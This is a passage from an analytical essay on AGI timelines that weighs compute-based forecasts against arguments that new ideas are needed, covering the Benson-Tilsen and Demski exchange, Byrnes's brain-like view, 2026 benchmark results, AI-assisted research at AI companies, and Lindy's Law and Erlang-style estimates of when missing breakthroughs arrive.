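Agreement between a corrected Bio Anchors and current forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two aren't independent. The AI Futures model still uses an effective-compute requirement, and AI Futures used a simple model of Davidson's in its November update. Many of the people involved read the same measurements and each other's work. If the assumption that enough compute produces AGI is wrong, most of these forecasts share the error.

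The record is evidence against the view that AI would stop improving once developers scaled up existing methods. Alexander goes further and says that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. He sees only two breaks in the trends. Training runs started growing faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and time horizons started growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He considers the second break too small to count as a new paradigm. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed early.

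A critic can answer that nobody agreed beforehand how big a change had to be to count. Reasoning training changed both how developers build models and how fast time horizons grow, and researchers record much of its benefit as algorithmic progress. They could record the gains from a more important new method the same way, and effective compute would still rise smoothly.

The critic can also point out that AGI hasn't arrived yet. If AGI needs a paradigm shift, we would expect to have seen neither the shift nor AGI so far, and that is the case. Alexander's verdict would count heavily against Yudkowsky if developers reached AGI with today's methods, but until they do, deep learning has not "succeeded early" in that sense.

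## Whether current methods lead to AGI, and how to time a missing idea

Critics of compute-based forecasts start from the premise that nobody knows how to build AGI. No developer has published a design that other researchers accept as sufficient, but existing ideas could be sufficient before anyone recognises it. The inventors of the Transformer couldn't have shown in 2017 that it would lead to chatbots that write software. So we can't estimate q, the probability that new ideas are needed, from the lack of a known path. We have to look at what current systems lack and how quickly developers have been adding it.

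### Expert opinion on scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This counts against the simplest kind of compute forecast, in which training runs grow and nothing else changes. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because developers also change their methods, and a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough can still expect someone to find the missing ideas within a few years.

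Sceptics also disagree about how much has to change. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, describes Yann LeCun as expecting that the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in time horizons, because an agent has to be fairly reliable to finish a task that takes people hours.

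### What Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about

In a written exchange from July 2025, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pressed another researcher, Abram Demski, to justify expecting AGI soon. Demski conceded many of the weaknesses of language models but still disagreed about when AGI will come. His forecast was for superintelligence, a system better than people at almost everything, which is more demanding than AGI. He initially gave it a 50–60% probability of arriving by about 2030.

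Benson-Tilsen's main claim is that language models hardly ever form ideas for themselves. A child learns to think of chairs largely independently and then attaches the word "chair" to the concept, whereas a model mostly copies the concept from text. An idea counts even if other people already have it, as long as the learner worked it out. Demski had noticed a related weakness while using models to study category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The models explained textbook material well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way, and their proofs of new theorems often assumed the conclusion.

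The two also agree that models need far more data than people do. Steven Byrnes told Liron Shapira, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), that a language model trains on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. This is true outside text as well. According to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, AlphaStar first learned from records of human StarCraft games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. Benson-Tilsen adds that models generalise unevenly, and that a person who knew everything a language model knows could combine it in ways the model can't.

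Demski's first argument was that models had progressed from roughly primary-school to postgraduate writing in six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted this and argued instead that developers keep changing the training method, and that each method has a higher ceiling:

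- Predicting text can take a model up to what people are able to write in large quantities.
- Training on human ratings, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, can take it up to what people can recognise as good.
- Reasoning training, which arrived in 2024, can take it up to what a computer can check, which may be far beyond what any person can do.

Demski thought the two changes showed that developers don't just keep scaling when a method stops producing gains. He was relying on this more than on compute. If the only change by mid-2030 were training runs 568 times as large, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance. He and Benson-Tilsen therefore agree that bigger training runs are probably not enough, but they disagree about how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

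Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about the evidence on data efficiency. Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With changes to the design and repeated passes over the same text, some models reached GPT-2's level. Benson-Tilsen objected that this is far below current models. Demski replied that he used to think Transformers couldn't represent human concepts efficiently, and on that view even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach. The entrants also had small budgets. Demski has a good case against a fundamental limit, but his suggestion that a larger effort could reach GPT-4's level is a guess.

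Demski doesn't think developers need to know in advance everything that is missing. They can find a weakness, fix it, and try again as often as they like. Benson-Tilsen expects this to produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative. He thinks the recent gains came largely from the stock of human text, and that a forecaster can't extrapolate them without knowing what will replace it.

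By the end, Demski had lowered his probability to about 30%. Developers had been making a major change in training about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI would have to do much of the research itself. Benson-Tilsen gave the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. Their estimates differ by a factor of seven or more, even though they accept most of the same observations. Demski's shift is weak evidence, because he admits that his median has ranged from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

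### Byrnes's brain-like alternative

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system that lets people found companies, do science and pick up new skills without anyone redesigning it. Such an algorithm clearly exists, but neuroscientists haven't worked out what it is. He thinks language models will never match it, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

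He guesses that somebody with the right algorithm could train a human-level system on roughly one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, developers passed the compute requirement years ago, and the date of AGI depends only on when somebody finds the algorithm. He calls the existing curves of compute against performance irrelevant to this. He estimates "probably 5–25 years", with little confidence. Most of that range falls before Cotra's original median of 2052, so a forecaster can reject language models as a route to AGI without predicting a late date.

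The brain shows that a suitable algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes points out that a simple answer can take a long time to discover, and compares the search to looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. The proof might be short, but that doesn't help anyone predict when it will be found.

In the early 2026 interview with Shapira, he withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau. Chess engines haven't plateaued, he says, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says only that language models will remain weaker than people in some respects, especially on tasks unlike anything in their training data. This claim is more defensible but harder to test, because most new results are compatible with it.

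### What the results of 2026 change

Two tests give direct evidence on whether models can handle unfamiliar problems. The first is Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics test FrontierMath. The second, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into interactive environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all of these environments. A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends partly on its harness, the software that connects the model to the environment and manages its memory.

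| Test | Earlier best score | Score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with context management designed by OpenAI | none | 99.9% |

The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). They aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test between them and cut it from 50 problems to 43. But GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Demski's complaint that models fail once a question departs from the textbook is much weaker than it was in 2025.

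The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that both September scores on ARC-AGI-3 are from the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. The foundation uses the lower score, 62.7%, to compare models and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The 37-percentage-point gap supports Demski in one respect, because better handling of context removed nearly all the remaining failures. Benson-Tilsen could answer that OpenAI's engineers designed that handling, whereas people solve the environments without outside help. Even the lower score is hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have seen.

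The scores don't measure whether models can learn as people do. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that developers pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. If models would soon be able to learn such skills on the job, he argues, this spending would be a waste. Developers might pay for the environments anyway because the skills earn money now, so his observation is only moderate evidence that human-like learning is some way off.

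Benson-Tilsen would object to using benchmarks at all. To build one, researchers need short tasks, clear success and many similar examples, so they leave out work that takes years and is hard to score. This is a reasonable objection, but it also protects his position from most evidence. Demski worries that people can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet. Benson-Tilsen did, however, name three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

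1. come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
2. do insightful science without help
3. match current models after training on 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times).

Results in mathematics challenge the second prediction. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts hold up, it will be hard to argue that language models can't contribute to research mathematics. However, proving a result is different from inventing a concept that other mathematicians adopt, and they will need time to judge whether the manuscripts contain any such concepts. The manuscripts don't test the third prediction, because neither benchmark scores nor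 proofs measure how much data a model needed.

A commenter on the dialogue thought Benson-Tilsen should have focused on language models' lack of agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, instead of their lack of original ideas. As evidence, he cited their terrible decisions when running a vending-machine business and their struggles to finish a Pokémon game, both in 2025. He promised to change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8–16 hours. Less than a year later, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Whether METR's tasks are realistic enough is debatable, since Naam's estimates for companies' internal work are much shorter, but the evidence has weakened the objection about agency more than the one about original ideas.

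### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

If current methods aren't enough, AI systems might still help people find better ones, even if the systems aren't creative at all. Demski argues that AI research has long had more ideas than people to implement them. A professor's design for a complete system might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If models reduced that to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea and learn from the results.

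Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up research, but doubts that it will more than double the pace of progress towards AGI. The ideas he has in mind are ones that most researchers never have, and extra time doesn't reliably produce them. He also thinks the large companies are mostly working on something else. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers, but not in a fundamentally different way from earlier tools.

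Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid automation of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made those ratings and people still supervise the work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

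In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, the original authors were judging questions they had already answered in their own way, and newer models have come out since. Still, the results fit the companies' descriptions, in which AI does most of the implementation and people decide what is worth doing.

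METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is the best evidence that this already matters, but it measures the pace of the company's existing programme. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. They warn that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimisation without being able to find every kind of algorithmic improvement. They want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would be more informative than the share of code it wrote.

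How much AI shortens the wait for a missing idea depends on how researchers would otherwise spend that time. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI they would need ten years to find the idea and make it work, and that AI makes implementation ten times faster but doesn't help them find the idea.

| Share of the ten years spent on implementation | Wait with AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years |
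| 90% | 1.9 years |

Demski's position is close to the bottom row, and Benson-Tilsen's is close to the top. We can't tell which row we are in from the share of code that AI writes, because that share measures how much implementation AI has taken over, not how much of the remaining problem is implementation.

### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's Law

Some forecasters try to estimate when a missing idea will arrive without knowing what it is. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as large as the Transformer, and asks how long such a breakthrough usually takes. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted T years, we should expect it to last about T more.

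The formula follows from one assumption, that we are at a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs. Let G be the full length of the gap. The fraction that has already passed, T/G, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next breakthrough arrives within t years if G is at most T + t, which is the same as saying that T/G is at least T/(T + t). The probability of this is

P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

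The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so T is 9. The chance of a comparable breakthrough is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. There is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years. Alexander argues that even a confirmed sceptic about language models should take seriously the possibility of AGI within a few years.

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough starts the clock. Alexander lists several landmarks, and the table applies his formula to them.

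| Last breakthrough of the required size | T in 2026 | Next within 3 years | Next within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs only another change like reasoning training gets a 60% chance within three years, while one who thinks it needs an idea as fundamental as the multi-layer network gets 5%. Choosing a row requires knowing how fundamental the missing idea is, which is most of what Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about.

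Breakthroughs are also easier to count in hindsight. A paper from 2025 might turn out to be as important as the Transformer, in which case the last breakthrough was more recent than we think. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that researchers will reach AGI through a long grind and find no key insights when they look back, which would leave no breakthroughs to use in the formula.

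Even with the right T, the formula only estimates when the next large breakthrough will come, and that breakthrough may not be the one required for AGI. If the chance that it is were only one in three, the 25% would fall to about 8%. Developers would also need time to exploit it. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander expects the next transition to be much faster, because most of that time was spent scaling up and the computers now exist.

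Alexander regards his estimate of the wait as an upper bound, since the field has far more researchers than in 2017 and AI can increasingly help them. Benson-Tilsen would reply that original work has grown much less. Alexander also thinks developers have several alternative methods waiting, and that if scaling stalled they would try them all and resume progress within months. That holds if one of those methods works. New methods have replaced stalled ones before, but we only know about the replacements that succeeded.

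A forecaster can avoid counting breakthroughs by applying the same kind of reasoning to AGI itself. Tom Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors" does this, starting from how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the method, which defines an attempt in three ways and gives a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. This is much lower than most of the ten-year figures in the table, although this method also leaves out, by design, almost everything we know about how AI works.

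### When several ideas are missing

Alexander's calculation assumes that one breakthrough is enough. Benson-Tilsen's suggestion of a mixture of Erlang distributions doesn't. If ideas arrive at random, one every m years on average, and AGI needs k of them in sequence, the chance of having them all within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/m

For k = 1, only the 1 remains inside the brackets. For k = 2, the brackets contain 1 + x, and so on.

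The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows the chance of finding the missing ideas within ten years if ideas arrive every nine years on average, and the chance if AI or a larger field doubles that rate. The last column treats the rate as uncertain, in a way that gives Alexander's formula, t/(T + t), for a single idea. The chance of finding k ideas is then this value raised to the power k.

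| Ideas needed | One every 9 years | One every 4.5 years | Rate uncertain, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% | 53% |
| 2 | 30% | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% | 15% |

If AGI needs three missing ideas instead of one, the chance falls from 67% to 10%, so Alexander's conclusion depends on the number of ideas at least as much as on T. Faster research helps most when several ideas are missing. Doubling the rate raises the chance by about a third if AGI needs one idea, and almost quadruples it if AGI needs three.

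Using the same formula, at one idea every nine years, Benson-Tilsen's 3–10% chance of AGI in the first 10 to 15 years corresponds to about four missing ideas. But four ideas would give a median wait of 33 years, and his median of 2075 was 52 years away when he wrote. A mixture explains the difference, with some weight on only a few missing ideas, which keeps an early date possible, and some on many, which pushes the median back.

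The Erlang formula assumes that researchers can't start looking for the second idea until they have the first. If they could look for all the ideas at once, each with an average wait of nine years, the ten-year chance would be 45% for two ideas and 30% for three. Benson-Tilsen, who expects a sequence, would use the Erlang formula's lower figures.

Nobody has measured how often such ideas are found, either. If one is found every 45 years on average, the slow end of the range estimated earlier, the chance of finding at least one within ten years is 20%. If one is found every 18 months, the fast end, the chance of finding at least three in that time is 96%.

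These calculations show that AGI could arrive early even if q is high. In the earlier example, where q was 0.9, scaling alone gave a 4% chance of AGI within five years. If developers already have enough compute to use the missing ideas, and one idea arrives every nine years on average, the total chance rises to about 43% with one idea missing, 14% with two, and 6% with three.
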